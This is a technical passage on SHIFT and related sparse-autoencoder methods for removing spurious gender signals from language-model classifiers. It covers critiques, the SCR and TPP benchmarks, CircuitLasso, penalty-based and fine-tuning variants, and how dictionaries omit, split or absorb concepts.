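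The critics also tried leaving out the sparse autoencoder. They deleted pronouns, possessive pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained a new probe on the ambiguous set. At layer 1 of Pythia-70M (the second layer, since the count starts at zero), the probe reached 93.7% profession accuracy and 89.2% on the worst group, compared with 93.1% and 89.0% for SHIFT with retraining.

This comparison depends on the choice of layer. At layer 4, which the SHIFT experiment used, word deletion gave only 86.5%, well below SHIFT with retraining. If the critics chose layer 1 by its score on the balanced set, they used information that Marks and colleagues had deliberately avoided using on Pythia-70M. But this weakens the criticism only slightly, because a developer who knew that the task depended on vocabulary would have good reason to try an early layer.

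The critics went further and trained probes directly on the embeddings of a different model. Since an embedding ignores context, the average over a biography reflects only which words it contains and how often. For a biography of n tokens with embeddings e_1 to e_n, the probe's weighted sum is

w·h̄ = (w·e_1 + w·e_2 + … + w·e_n)/n

Each word thus has a fixed score, and the biography's score is the average. Suppose "she" scores +6, "he" −6, "patients" +3, "hospital" +4, and all other words 0. "She cares for patients at a hospital" has seven words and averages 13/7, or 1.86. The same sentence with "he" averages 1/7, or 0.14, barely on the nurse side of zero. Deleting the pronoun gives both sentences an average of 7/6, or 1.17. Zeroing a feature that carries the pronoun's whole contribution gives both 7/7, or 1, because the pronoun's position still counts towards the average. For a classifier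 like this, ablating the right embedding feature is practically the same as deleting the word.

On those embeddings, a probe trained on the ambiguous set without the gendered words reached 92.7% accuracy on the balanced set, while one trained on balanced data with the words left in reached 89%. The critics note that the first probe may have scored higher by chance in that run, but both results show that averaging single-word scores is enough to tell nurses from professors.

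By contrast, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that deleting first names, pronouns and titles did not close the gender gaps in their occupation classifiers. The results probably differ because the tasks differ. Weaker traces of gender survive the deletion, but the biographies of nurses and professors differ so much in vocabulary that a probe can tell them apart largely without those traces. Telling surgeons from physicians is harder, so a classifier might rely more on the remaining traces of gender.

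### What the criticism leaves standing

The critics conclude that the nurse-and-professor task, like any similarly simple dataset, is a poor way to judge SHIFT, not that SHIFT is a bad method. They would prefer tests in which the classifier has to use something the model infers from context, such as whether a statement is deceptive, and in which SHIFT has to outperform simple alternatives such as deleting words.

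One reply accepted the criticism but distinguished between whether the method works as intended and whether it is better than simpler methods. Ablation might have left enough gender information in the activations for a retrained probe to learn the same rule again, and the experiment showed that this did not happen. It did not show that the method is better than simpler ones, since word deletion does about as well.

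The reply also warned against defending SHIFT on the grounds that word deletion will fail on harder tasks while nothing suggests that SHIFT will. If SHIFT succeeded on the biographies only because it amounted to deleting gendered words, it might fail in the same cases as word deletion. The best evidence against this comes from the runs without embedding features, including the whole Gemma run, but the reply called that evidence very weak. This caution seems right, because a feature in a later layer can use context but doesn't have to, and many of the 67 features for Pythia-70M just detect gendered pronouns or names. Karvonen and colleagues reached 90% on Pythia-70M with a single TopK dictionary at the probe's own layer, instead of the original procedure's 16 dictionaries. Their version needs much less compute, but it leaves open whether the ablated features did more than detect which words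 were present.

Researchers still use the task. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same biographies to test CircuitLasso, a faster way to find the features behind an output. The paper reports profession accuracy comparable to SHIFT's or slightly better, with fewer features and less running time. The task is suitable for testing whether a faster search finds equally useful features, but a high score cannot show that either method would handle a signal that depends on context.

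Despite this criticism, SHIFT still has one advantage over word deletion. To delete gendered words, a developer must already suspect gender and decide which words to remove. SHIFT's feature list has so many entries for pronouns and names that a reader who had no idea what was wrong with the classifier would probably have noticed gender within a few minutes.

Marks and colleagues did not test this, because they had built the bias into the data and knew what to look for. If the classifier had worked from single words, the bias could probably have been found without a dictionary, since "she" and "her" would have been near the top of a list of words ranked by score. The advantage would matter more for something like the inverted colours in Mount Sinai's X-ray archive, which nobody suspected and which cannot be removed by deleting a word. But the dictionary would need to contain a feature for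 the inversion that a person could recognise, and the results on biographies do not show how likely that is.

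## Larger models, automated judges and edits during training

Marks and colleagues used SHIFT on one classifier at a time, in models that are small by current standards. Larger models and more classifiers require more work to train the dictionaries, more computation to search them for the features that matter, and more of a person's time to read what the search finds.

### What grows with scale

A dictionary stores one row of encoder weights and one direction for each feature, so its number of weights is about twice the number of activation coordinates times the number of features. For each Pythia-70M dictionary, that is 2 × 512 × 32,768, or about 34 million weights. All 19 together have about 640 million, nine times as many as the language model they describe. An activation in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 coordinates, so a dictionary with a million features for just one place in the model has about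 4.6 billion weights, more than the whole model.

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 autoencoders to compare designs. They used the same amount of text for every dictionary size, so the computation grew in proportion to the number of features, with about 16 times as much for 65,000 features as for 4,000. Many of their measures were near their final values after 50 million of the 500 million training tokens, although they warn that small numerical gains can hide important improvements. A developer can skip this training if someone has already published dictionaries for the model, as with the Gemma Scope collection.

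On one task, SHIFT's search time and the number of features to review grew much more slowly than model size. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* reports that the search took 258 seconds and selected 49 features on Pythia-70M, 371 seconds and 65 features on Gemma-2-2B, and 908 seconds and 71 features on Gemma-2-9B. The largest model has more than 100 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its search took only 3.5 times as long and selected about 45% more features. The number of features also depends on the threshold.

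Those times exclude reading, which probably takes longer. At two minutes per feature, a person would need almost two and a half hours to read 71 features, compared with 15 minutes for the search. Reading for a hundred classifiers would take more than 230 hours. Classifiers built on the same model can share feature labels, but relevance depends on the task, so someone must judge it again for every classifier unless a program can do it.

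### Turning SHIFT into an automatic score

In their 2024 paper, Karvonen and colleagues replaced the person with a language model. They wanted to compare autoencoders, not repair classifiers, so they reduced the outcome to one number, the spurious correlation removal (SCR) score:

SCR = (A_ablated − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

All three terms are accuracies on the intended concept, measured on balanced data. A_base is the accuracy of the biased probe, A_ablated is its accuracy after ablation, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the intended concept. For SHIFT on Pythia-70M, the score is

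(88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 26.6 / 31.1 = 0.86

A score of 0 means ablation did not help, and a score of 1 means it closed the whole gap. A negative score means it made the probe worse.

The score does not include retraining, so it can make a successful edit look poor. In Marks and colleagues' Gemma-2-2B run, ablation alone would score 0.30, compared with 1.00 after retraining.

Karvonen and colleagues used two datasets. They took pairs of professions (professors and nurses, architects and journalists) from the Bias in Bios biographies, with profession and gender as the two concepts. They also took pairs of product categories, such as books and CDs, from a collection of Amazon reviews, with the category and the reviewer's sentiment as the two concepts. They chose pairs for which the biased probe had at least 60% accuracy on both concepts, because there is little to remove from a probe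 that doesn't use one of them.

Their probes on Gemma-2-2B relied mainly on profession, so for that model they reversed the task by removing profession to improve gender classification. The table gives the best result from any autoencoder they tried.

| Model and professions | Concept removed | Accuracy on the other concept before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, professor or nurse | Gender | 72% | 91% |
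| Pythia-70M, architect or journalist | Gender | 63% | 88% |
| Gemma-2-2B, professor or nurse | Profession | 64% | 83% |
| Gemma-2-2B, architect or journalist | Profession | 69% | 94% |

Reversing the task is reasonable when comparing dictionaries, because either concept can test whether a dictionary separates the two. But an average SCR score then combines cases where the edit removes an unwanted signal with cases where it removes one a developer would normally want to keep.

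### Who chooses the features

The program first ranks features by their influence on a probe. It uses a dictionary at the probe's own layer, so the ranking needs only a multiplication:

influence = (w·v) × (mean strength in one class − mean strength in the other)

Here w is the probe's weight vector and v is the feature's direction, as in the earlier formula for the effect of ablation. This formula replaces the feature's mean strength with the difference in mean strength between the classes. A comma feature with a mean strength of 0.8 in both classes therefore has an influence of 0, whatever its direction. The program keeps the features with the largest influence, positive or negative, for example the top 50.

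One version of the method then uses a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to judge those features. For each feature, the judge receives five passages that activate the feature and the five tokens the feature promotes most, and rates from 0 to 4 how closely the feature relates to each of several named concepts. The program ablates the features that the judge rates as unrelated to the intended concept.

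The other version uses a second probe instead of a judge. It trains this probe to predict the spurious signal and ablates the features that most influence the probe. For the biographies, this requires gender labels on people whose gender and profession do not follow the stereotype, because a second probe trained on the ambiguous set would be the same as the biased one.

The version without a judge therefore chooses features using labels for the spurious signal. Its score measures how cleanly a dictionary lets someone remove a concept they already know about. It does not test whether a reader who had never thought of gender would have found that concept. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) describes SAEBench's SCR test as ablating the features most associated with the spurious attribute, so SAEBench's rankings have the same limitation.

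Across autoencoders, Karvonen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between the scores with and without the judge's filter, which leaves about a third of the variation in one score unexplained by the other. Both scores would mostly identify the same autoencoders as good, but could rank close cases differently. The correlation is also little evidence of whether the judge was right about any particular feature.

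To check the judge, the researchers labelled 60 examples by hand and revised the prompt where the ratings differed. Afterwards, Cohen's kappa between the judge and the researchers was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If two raters would agree 70% of the time by chance, a kappa of 0.44 means they agree about 83% of the time. The judge's usual mistake was to miss a real connection. In the biographies, if the judge misses a feature's connection to nursing, the program will ablate a feature it should keep.

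To test more concepts, the same paper introduced targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which doesn't require a spurious signal and so works on any text dataset with several classes. TPP trains one probe for each class, such as each of several professions. It then ablates the features that most support one class and compares the drop in that probe's accuracy with the drop in the others'. If the nurse probe's accuracy falls from 90% to 60% while the other probes fall from 90% to 88%, the difference is 28 points, or 0.28. The classes are known in advance, so TPP does not test discovery either.

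### Which dictionaries score best

In the 2024 experiments on Gemma-2-2B, TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries had higher SCR scores than plain ReLU ones. They did best with 20 to 100 features active per token.

SAEBench compared seven dictionary designs. Among dictionaries with 65,000 features trained on Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka dictionaries had the best SCR scores in the usual range of 40 to 200 active features, and plain ReLU dictionaries had the worst. Matryoshka dictionaries were slightly worse at reconstructing activations, so a developer who chose by reconstruction error alone might pick a less suitable dictionary. Matryoshka dictionaries had no advantage on the smaller Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work well.

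For most dictionary designs, the SCR score fell as the dictionary grew from 4,000 to 65,000 features, while Matryoshka dictionaries generally improved. The researchers suspect feature splitting caused the drop. If a large dictionary spreads gender over dozens of features, ablating 20 of them removes only part of the signal. A Matryoshka dictionary may avoid this because its training favours keeping the general feature. Ablating 20 features also changes a smaller share of a large dictionary, but the researchers consider this a less likely explanation because the larger dictionaries still did worse when they varied the number of ablated features.

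### How far to trust the score

Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, later examined its measures and recommended that researchers stop using both SCR and TPP.

Part of the problem is that SCR scores are noisy. Chanin scored the same Gemma-2-2B dictionary five times with different random seeds. With 10 features ablated, the mean SCR score was 0.174, and a difference between two dictionaries scored once each would have to be at least 0.031 to be reliable. With 500 features ablated, the mean was 0.351 and the required difference was 0.086. In 2025 and 2026, researchers reported higher SCR scores from ensembles of several autoencoders and from a method called aligned training, but such gains are weak evidence of improvement unless they exceed the noise.

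SCR scores also fell as the autoencoders trained when 500 features were ablated. With 10 ablated, they still fell for both BatchTopK dictionaries Chanin tested, but not for the two Matryoshka ones. Taken literally, the falling scores would mean that training made these dictionaries worse.

The third test used artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions, so Chanin could measure how well each of 35 autoencoders had recovered them. An ideal score would rank the autoencoders by how well they did this. The rank correlation between SCR and recovery was +0.65 with 10 features ablated, −0.15 with 100 and −0.64 with 500. Even with 10, a perfect dictionary made from the true directions scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders.

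The fixed number of ablated features might explain this. Suppose a perfect dictionary has exactly one gender feature. Ablating ten features removes gender along with nine other things, some of which may help identify the profession. In a worse dictionary, where gender is spread over ten features, the same ablation removes mostly gender and scores better. A person using SHIFT with the perfect dictionary would read the list and ablate only the gender feature. If this explanation is right, SCR underrates the dictionaries that would be easiest to use.

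TPP did no better. With 10 features ablated, it had almost no correlation with how well the autoencoders had recovered the true directions.

Chanin's recommendation seems right for comparing similar dictionaries. The Matryoshka result is harder to dismiss as noise, because Karvonen and colleagues report margins of 30–40% for hierarchical designs, whereas the reliable difference in Chanin's test with 10 ablated features was about 18% of the mean score. But a real difference in SCR may not make a dictionary better for finding an unsuspected signal, and neither study measured that.

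### Choosing features by sparse regression

CircuitLasso, the faster search from *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, avoids the repeated forward and backward passes that SHIFT needs. It runs the model once on each text, records the strengths of all the features at one layer, and averages them over tokens. It then trains a linear classifier on these averages, with weights a, by minimising

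prediction error + λ·(|a_1| + |a_2| + …)

The penalty sets most weights to zero or close to it. A person reads the features with the largest weights and identifies those related to gender, which the program then sets to zero. The researchers can then use the classifier as it is or retrain it without those features.

| Model | SHIFT: features selected | SHIFT: search time | CircuitLasso: features selected | CircuitLasso: search time |
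|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 49 | 258 s | 41 | 37 s |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65 | 371 s | 55 | 47 s |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71 | 908 s | 59 | 107 s |

CircuitLasso was seven to eight and a half times as fast. On Gemma-2-9B it saved about 13 minutes of computing time. If the counts in the table are the features a person has to read, it also saved 24 minutes of reading, at two minutes per feature, so the shorter list may matter more than the faster search. The feature counts are uncertain, however. The table gives SHIFT the same Pythia-70M accuracies as the original experiment, but it counts 49 features, while the original experiment listed 67 and removed 55.

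The next table shows profession accuracy on the balanced set, followed by accuracy on the worst group.

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% / 24.4% | 69.6% / 4.1% | 70.8% / 23.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probe | 83.3% / 67.7% | 90.1% / 86.8% | 94.7% / 91.5% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% / 76.0% | 72.8% / 43.7% | 77.1% / 67.9% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% / 89.0% | 94.2% / 92.4% | 96.0% / 90.3% |
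| CircuitLasso | 90.5% / 75.8% | 77.5% / 50.5% | 81.5% / 69.8% |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 94.2% / 88.7% | 95.1% / 92.9% | 96.9% / 91.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% / 91.4% | 95.1% / 91.7% | 95.7% / 90.5% |

With retraining, CircuitLasso's profession accuracy is about one point higher than SHIFT's on every model. The paper treats this as a side benefit and claims only that CircuitLasso is faster at similar accuracy, which is reasonable because the differences are so small. Both methods work on a model with 9 billion parameters, but on the two Gemma models they depend heavily on retraining.

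Some of CircuitLasso's figures are inconsistent. On Pythia-70M, before retraining, its profession accuracy is 90.5% and its gender accuracy is 50.1%. By the arithmetic used for the SHIFT results, every group's accuracy should then be at least about 81%, but the reported worst-group accuracy is 75.8%. The Gemma-2-2B row has the same problem. The paper describes its gender measure as how predictable gender is from the classifier's representation, so the calculation may differ from the one Marks and colleagues used.

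SHIFT's lead over the concept bottleneck probe, which needs only 20 keywords for the intended concept, also shrinks on the larger models. With retraining, SHIFT's profession accuracy is higher by 9.8 points on Pythia-70M, 4.1 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.3 on Gemma-2-9B. On Gemma-2-9B, the probe does slightly better on the worst group. All the good methods are close to the maximum on that model, so this task can no longer show much difference between them.

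SHIFT looks for the features that an existing probe uses, while CircuitLasso trains a new classifier on the features and edits that one. The new classifier's weights reliably show which features it uses, because its score is a weighted sum of feature strengths and removing a feature changes the score by exactly its weight times its strength. The weights would not reliably show which features a different classifier trained on the same labels uses, for the reason Guo and colleagues gave about correlation rankings. A developer auditing a classifier already in use therefore still needs a search like SHIFT's.

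Replacing the classifier also has the advantage that gender information in the reconstruction error cannot reach the new one, which receives only feature strengths. But if two features indicate gender equally well and one is twice as strong, the classifier can use the stronger one with half the weight, so the sparsity penalty can remove the weaker one from the list. If someone then removes the stronger feature, retraining could bring back the weaker one. This does not seem to have happened with the biographies, since gender accuracy after retraining was between 50.5% and 52.8% on all three models.

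### Penalising rejected features during training

A developer can penalize a classifier for using rejected features, rather than remove them and hope that retraining does not restore the signal. *Self-Regularization with Sparse Autoencoders for Controllable LLM-based Classification* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this by adding a penalty for overlap between the classifier's weights and those features.

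Their method has four steps:

1. Train a TopK dictionary of 65,536 features on general instructions and questions, then continue training it on the task's own texts. Features that are never active on those texts learn to reconstruct what the others miss.
2. For each feature, give a language model the ten text spans that activate it most. The model summarises them and rates their relevance to the task as "Yes", "Probably", "Maybe" or "No", following written guidelines. The method rejects every feature that has a clear meaning but no "Yes".
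3. Subtract the rejected features from each activation.
4. Train a linear classifier with weights θ on what remains, minimising its prediction error plus β·(|θ·v_1| + |θ·v_2| + …), where v_1, v_2 and so on are the rejected directions.

The ambiguous biographies show why the penalty can help. Suppose gender remains in the activations after subtraction and is 1.6 times as strong as profession. A classifier with a weight of 1 on gender and 0.4 on profession gives every female nurse a score of 1.6 + 0.4 = 2. A second classifier with weights of 0 and 2 gives the same score, so fitting the labels doesn't favor either one. The penalty favors the second, because it is β for the first and 0 for the second. A male nurse scores −1.6 + 0.4 = −1.2 with the first classifier and +2 with the second.

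Wu and colleagues tested the method on activations from the middle of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The first task was to detect toxic requests among 2,853 real user queries. The second was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred, using 2,985 pairs. The third was to tell pneumonia from an upper respiratory infection in conversations between patients and doctors. They report F1 scores averaged over six runs.

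| Method | Toxic requests | Preferred replies | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping only | 41.0 | 69.0 | 63.2 |
| Best other regularisation method | 44.8 | 71.5 | 65.2 |
| Rejected features subtracted, no penalty | 40.8 | 67.5 | 64.1 |
| Full method without task-specific dictionary training | 49.5 | 70.9 | 63.3 |
| Full method | 50.4 | 72.4 | 68.2 |

The gain on toxic requests is the most convincing because it is much larger than the variation between runs, and the test queries came from a different source than the training data. The method was less accurate on that task (75.6%) than prompting the language model (89.4%). But F1 is the better measure here, because only 7.3% of the queries are toxic and a program that labels every query harmless would be 92.7% accurate.

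The other gains are less certain. On preferred replies, the full method is only about one point ahead of the best alternative, and its 72.4 is the highest value Wu and colleagues found when they varied β on that task. On diagnosis, it leads by three points across six runs, but results vary by about six points between runs, so the lead is not reliable.

Subtracting the features without the penalty brought no clear improvement on any task. This seems to conflict with SHIFT, where ablation followed by ordinary retraining worked very well. The dictionaries may account for the difference. Wu and colleagues' dictionaries left 23–34% of the variation in the activations unexplained even after training on the task's texts, compared with 4–15% for the residual-stream dictionaries of Marks and colleagues, so more of an unwanted signal could survive subtraction. The tasks also differ, since SHIFT was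 tested on data with one deliberately planted spurious signal, unlike the toxic requests and medical conversations.

Better scores on these tasks do not prove that the method removed spurious signals, because any penalty on the weights can improve a classifier's performance on new data. A good control would penalise an equal number of randomly chosen features. The control matters because an activation has far fewer dimensions than the dictionary has features. If the judge rejects enough features to cover every dimension, no useful classifier can avoid them all, and the method becomes partly an ordinary penalty on large weights.

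The method is also more vulnerable to the judge's mistakes than SHIFT is, because the judge assesses every feature in the dictionary, not just those that influence the classifier, and people are unlikely to check most of its decisions. In the published examples, the judge sensibly rejected a feature for the word "According" and kept one for requests to find someone's home. However, it would also keep a spurious feature that looks relevant to the task.

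### Ablating directions while a model is fine-tuned

SHIFT and the penalty method do not change the language model's weights. Developers often fine-tune those weights by training the model further on examples of the task, and an ambiguous set of examples can then teach the whole model the wrong rule. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, ablates chosen directions throughout this training.

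For a single direction v of length 1, the ablation replaces each activation h with

h′ = h − (h·v)·v

Later layers receive h′, so they cannot reduce the training error by using v. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation represents gender and the second represents profession. Ablating the direction (1, 0) turns an activation of (2, 1) into (0, 1), so the later layers can learn only from profession.

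This removes more than setting one feature to zero does, because it removes everything along the direction, including the contributions of other features. In the two-dimensional dictionary from the section on sparse autoencoders, female pronouns had the direction (1, 0) and nursing vocabulary had (−0.6, 0.8). Removing the pronoun direction turns the nursing direction into (0, 0.8), shortening it by a fifth. Such losses add up when many directions are rejected.

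Ablating a concept during fine-tuning can prevent the model from learning a new reliance on it at that point in the network, but does not erase an existing one, which takes effect again if the developer switches the ablation off after training. For weights w that apply directly to h′, the training signal is proportional to h′, which has no component along v, so training leaves the part of w along v unchanged. A new probe whose weights all start at zero will therefore not learn to use v. But if a pretrained model already gives gender a weight of 0.5, that weight will still be 0.5 after training.

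Fine-tuning can also change the layers before the ablation so that they encode gender in a direction nobody has rejected, and the model could learn to use that direction. The dictionary describes the model as it was before fine-tuning, so it might have no feature for the new direction. A developer who uses this method should repeat the search on the fine-tuned model, which may require training a new dictionary.

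## Concepts the dictionary omits, splits or mixes

A feature list may have no entry for gender because the model does not represent gender. In that case the classifier cannot use it, since the model's activations are the classifier's only input. But the model may also represent gender when the dictionary has no feature for it, or the dictionary may spread gender over several features, some with labels that do not mention it. In either of those cases, a person can reject every feature that looks like gender while the classifier continues to use it.

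### What stays in the reconstruction error

A concept without a feature ends up in the reconstruction error, which SHIFT adds back, so the classifier still receives it.

The share of variance a dictionary leaves unexplained is a poor measure of how much its omissions matter. Suppose gender moves an activation by +1 or −1 along one direction, which contributes a variance of 1, and everything else in the activation has a total variance of 24. A dictionary that reconstructs everything except gender leaves 1/25, or 4%, unexplained, which is as good as the best residual-stream dictionary for Pythia-70M. A probe that reads only gender would get its whole signal from the reconstruction error, so ablating the dictionary's features would not remove any of it.

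Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, showed that small dictionaries leave concepts out. They compared eight dictionaries, of 768 to 98,304 features, for one layer of GPT-2 small. The 1,536-feature dictionary has a feature for the phrase "make sure", while the nearest features in the 768-feature dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. When the "make sure" feature is active, the smaller dictionary's squared error is 22% higher than on other inputs, and the larger dictionary's is 13% higher. The pattern was similar on average across the 657 features of the larger dictionary that had no close counterpart in the smaller one.

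They also copied features from the larger dictionary into the smaller one, one at a time. Features without a close counterpart tended to lower the error, so they supplied information that the smaller dictionary lacked. Features with a close counterpart tended to raise it, because the combined dictionary then counted the same information twice.

Adding features reduces the error slowly. Between the smallest and largest of the eight dictionaries, the number of features grew 128-fold and the squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14. The last doubling lowered the error by only 6%.

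### Rare concepts

How often a concept occurs has a large influence on whether it gets a feature. Suppose a concept has strength s and a direction at right angles to everything else. Without a feature, it adds s² to the training loss each time it occurs. With a feature of its own, the best strength is s − λ/2, as in the earlier calculation, and the loss falls by (s − λ/2)². If the concept occurs on a share p of all tokens, then

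average saving = p·(s − λ/2)²

With a sparsity coefficient of λ = 0.1, learning a punctuation feature that has strength 2 on 5% of tokens lowers the average loss per token by 0.19. Learning a concept that has strength 10 on one token in a million lowers it by 0.0001. The punctuation feature therefore reduces the loss about 1,900 times as much, even though the rare concept is five times as strong when it appears.

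In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) describe a large dictionary from work by Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic. It had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods but none for smaller places such as coffee shops or street intersections. Templeton and colleagues estimated that a concept found once in a billion tokens might need a dictionary with a billion features. Such a concept would appear about twice in the 2 billion tokens used to train the Pythia-70M dictionaries.

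A dictionary trained on general data may omit a concept that is rare in that data but common in the task. Inverted colours affected a whole department's X-rays in Mount Sinai's archive, but a dictionary trained on ordinary photographs would have had almost no examples of them.

Some concepts may also need more than one direction. Leask and colleagues mention a finding by Engels and colleagues that the activations of one group of GPT-2 features form a cycle when they reconstruct the names of weekdays. Seven points on a circle need a plane, which a dictionary can cover with several features, each active for some of the days. If a hospital's classifier relied on the day of admission, a person testing this would have to find all of those features or remove the whole plane.

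### Fitting the dictionary to the task

A developer can train the dictionary on more relevant text instead of making it larger. Muhamed and colleagues call the result a specialised sparse autoencoder. They start with a general dictionary and a few examples from the task, use a search program to find similar passages in a large collection, and continue training the dictionary on those passages.

They tried this with SHIFT on the nurse-and-professor task. They searched The Pile using five biographies as the query, which returned 8 million tokens, and then trained all the Pythia-70M dictionaries on this text once. In a second comparison, they first cut each general dictionary to 4,096 of its 32,768 features, to imitate one that lacks relevant concepts.

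| Dictionaries | Retrained probe? | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | No | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| General | Yes | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | No | 90.2% | 53.4% | 88.5% |
| Specialised | Yes | 93.4% | 51.9% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to an eighth | No | 80.5% | 68.2% | 48.6% |
| General, cut to an eighth | Yes | 80.0% | 68.8% | 57.1% |
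| Specialised, from the cut version | No | 89.6% | 52.2% | 78.8% |
| Specialised, from the cut version | Yes | 93.2% | 52.1% | 88.5% |

Muhamed and colleagues emphasise a 12.5-point gain in worst-group accuracy before retraining, from 76.0% to 88.5%. But by the arithmetic used for the original SHIFT results, the specialised version averages 86.8% on male nurses and female professors, so its worst-group accuracy cannot be 88.5%. The same average for the general dictionaries is 84.5%, which suggests a much smaller improvement.

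The two kinds of dictionary may also have been tested differently. Muhamed and colleagues used gender labels from the balanced set to choose features, then tried ablating between 1 and 200 of them and kept the number that gave the best profession accuracy on development data. Their figures for the general dictionaries are identical to those Marks and colleagues obtained with a human judge and a fixed set of 55 features. If Muhamed and colleagues copied those figures, part of the gain may come from the tuning. Either way, the two kinds of dictionary differ by half a point or less after retraining.

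The rows for the cut dictionaries show how omission affects SHIFT. With seven eighths of the features removed, the edited classifier was right about nearly 99% of the male professors and female nurses but only 62% of the male nurses and female professors. Retraining did not help, because the activations still contained enough gender signal for the probe to learn. Specialised training then recovered nearly all of the lost performance.

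A dictionary that has been cut down omits more common concepts than one trained at the smaller size. The features in an ordinary dictionary are in arbitrary order, so the cut kept effectively a random eighth of them. A dictionary trained with 4,096 features from the start would probably have had one for a word as common as "she".

Specialised training also depends on which passages the search returns. If the five biographies all describe female nurses and male professors, the passages may show the same correlation, and the dictionary would be less likely to learn separate features for gender and profession. A developer could reduce this risk by mixing in general text.

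Muhamed and colleagues tested another way to help rare concepts, which they did not apply to the biographies. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so badly reconstructed rare tokens hardly count. Their alternative replaces the average with

(1/t)·log(average of e^(t·loss))

If two tokens have losses of 1 and 3, the ordinary average is 2. This formula gives 2.43 for t = 1 and 2.93 for t = 10, so the result approaches the larger loss as t grows. On a small model trained on children's stories, the method lowered the largest errors but slightly raised the average error. A developer looking for an unusual shortcut might accept that trade-off.

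### When a general feature goes silent

A dictionary can have a feature for a concept and still miss many of the concept's occurrences. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this with the first letters of words, because these are easy to check. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that asked for a word's first letter and examined which features supplied the answer.

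Sometimes a letter was split between two features. In one dictionary, one feature represented capital "L" and another represented lower-case "l". This is ordinary feature splitting, and it does little harm if the reader finds both features.

The feature for words starting with S was more misleading. It was active on most such words, with an F1 of 0.81, so a reader could reasonably have labelled it "starts with S". But it was inactive on "short", where a different feature, active on variants of that word, supplied the letter information. This second feature's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main feature's. However, it was about five times as active on "short" as the main feature was on other S words, so it contributed about as much letter information.

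Chanin and colleagues found that ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's spelling of "short". The effect was no longer significant when they first removed the part of the feature's direction that pointed towards "starts with S". They call this absorption, because the specific "short" feature has absorbed part of the more general "starts with S" feature.

The sparsity penalty causes some features to stay inactive on texts that contain their concept. Suppose the directions for "female" and "midwifery" are unit vectors F and M, at right angles to each other, and every text about midwifery in the dictionary's training data concerns a woman. A text about a midwife then has the activation F + M. If the dictionary has one feature for each direction, both must be active at strength 1, for a total of 2. If the midwifery feature instead points along F + M, it can reconstruct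 the activation perfectly at strength 1.41 while the "female" feature stays inactive. The total strength is lower, so the penalty is too.

Chanin and colleagues prove the general result for a specific feature that never occurs without the general feature. In their proof, the combined direction is longer than 1, so the total strength falls from 2 to 1 instead of to 1.41. Absorption lowers the penalty in both cases.

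In this example, absorption changes what happens when someone ablates the feature labelled "female":

| Text about | Activation | After ablation, no absorption | After ablation, with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman, no occupation given | F | 0 | 0 |
| A midwife | F + M | M | F + M |

The mostly-gender probe from the first section has a weight of 1.5 on gender and 0.5 on profession, so removing the gender feature should lower the midwife's score from 2 to 0.5. With absorption, the score stays at 2. The midwifery feature would be on the list because it has a large indirect effect, but a judge would probably keep it as evidence of a medical occupation. Rejecting it would remove both the gender information and the evidence about the occupation.

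A possible remedy is to remove the direction F from the whole activation, as concept ablation fine-tuning does, instead of setting one feature's strength to zero. F + M then becomes M. This works if the "female" feature still has a clean direction. The general feature did in Chanin and colleagues' toy experiments, where only the encoder had learned the exceptions.

The midwife case is an inference, since Chanin and colleagues tested letters, not gender. Not all midwives are women, which should weaken the effect. In a toy experiment where the specific concept occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general feature still fired when the two occurred together, but its strength fell from 1.00 to 0.67. Ablating it would then remove only part of the general concept.

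Absorption is common. Chanin and colleagues found it in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and found it more often in dictionaries that were larger or had fewer active features. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases in which the main feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly activates in its place. *Tree SAE* (2026), which presents a design for learning hierarchies of features, still measures absorption with the same first-letter task, so it is much less clear how often absorption affects concepts such as gender. Absorption cannot have hidden much gender information in the original SHIFT experiment, where gender accuracy fell to 52% after retraining.

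### Features that combine concepts

Larger dictionaries can also merge concepts that smaller ones keep apart. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough to describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one has to be active. This lowers the sparsity penalty, so training favours the combinations even if colour and shape are independent.

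For biographies with two genders and 28 occupations, a dictionary could learn 30 separate features, one for each gender and each occupation, or 56 combined features, one for each pair. The combined dictionary would have no gender feature to ablate. A judge would find features such as "female nurse" and "male professor", and rejecting them would remove the intended occupation signal along with gender.

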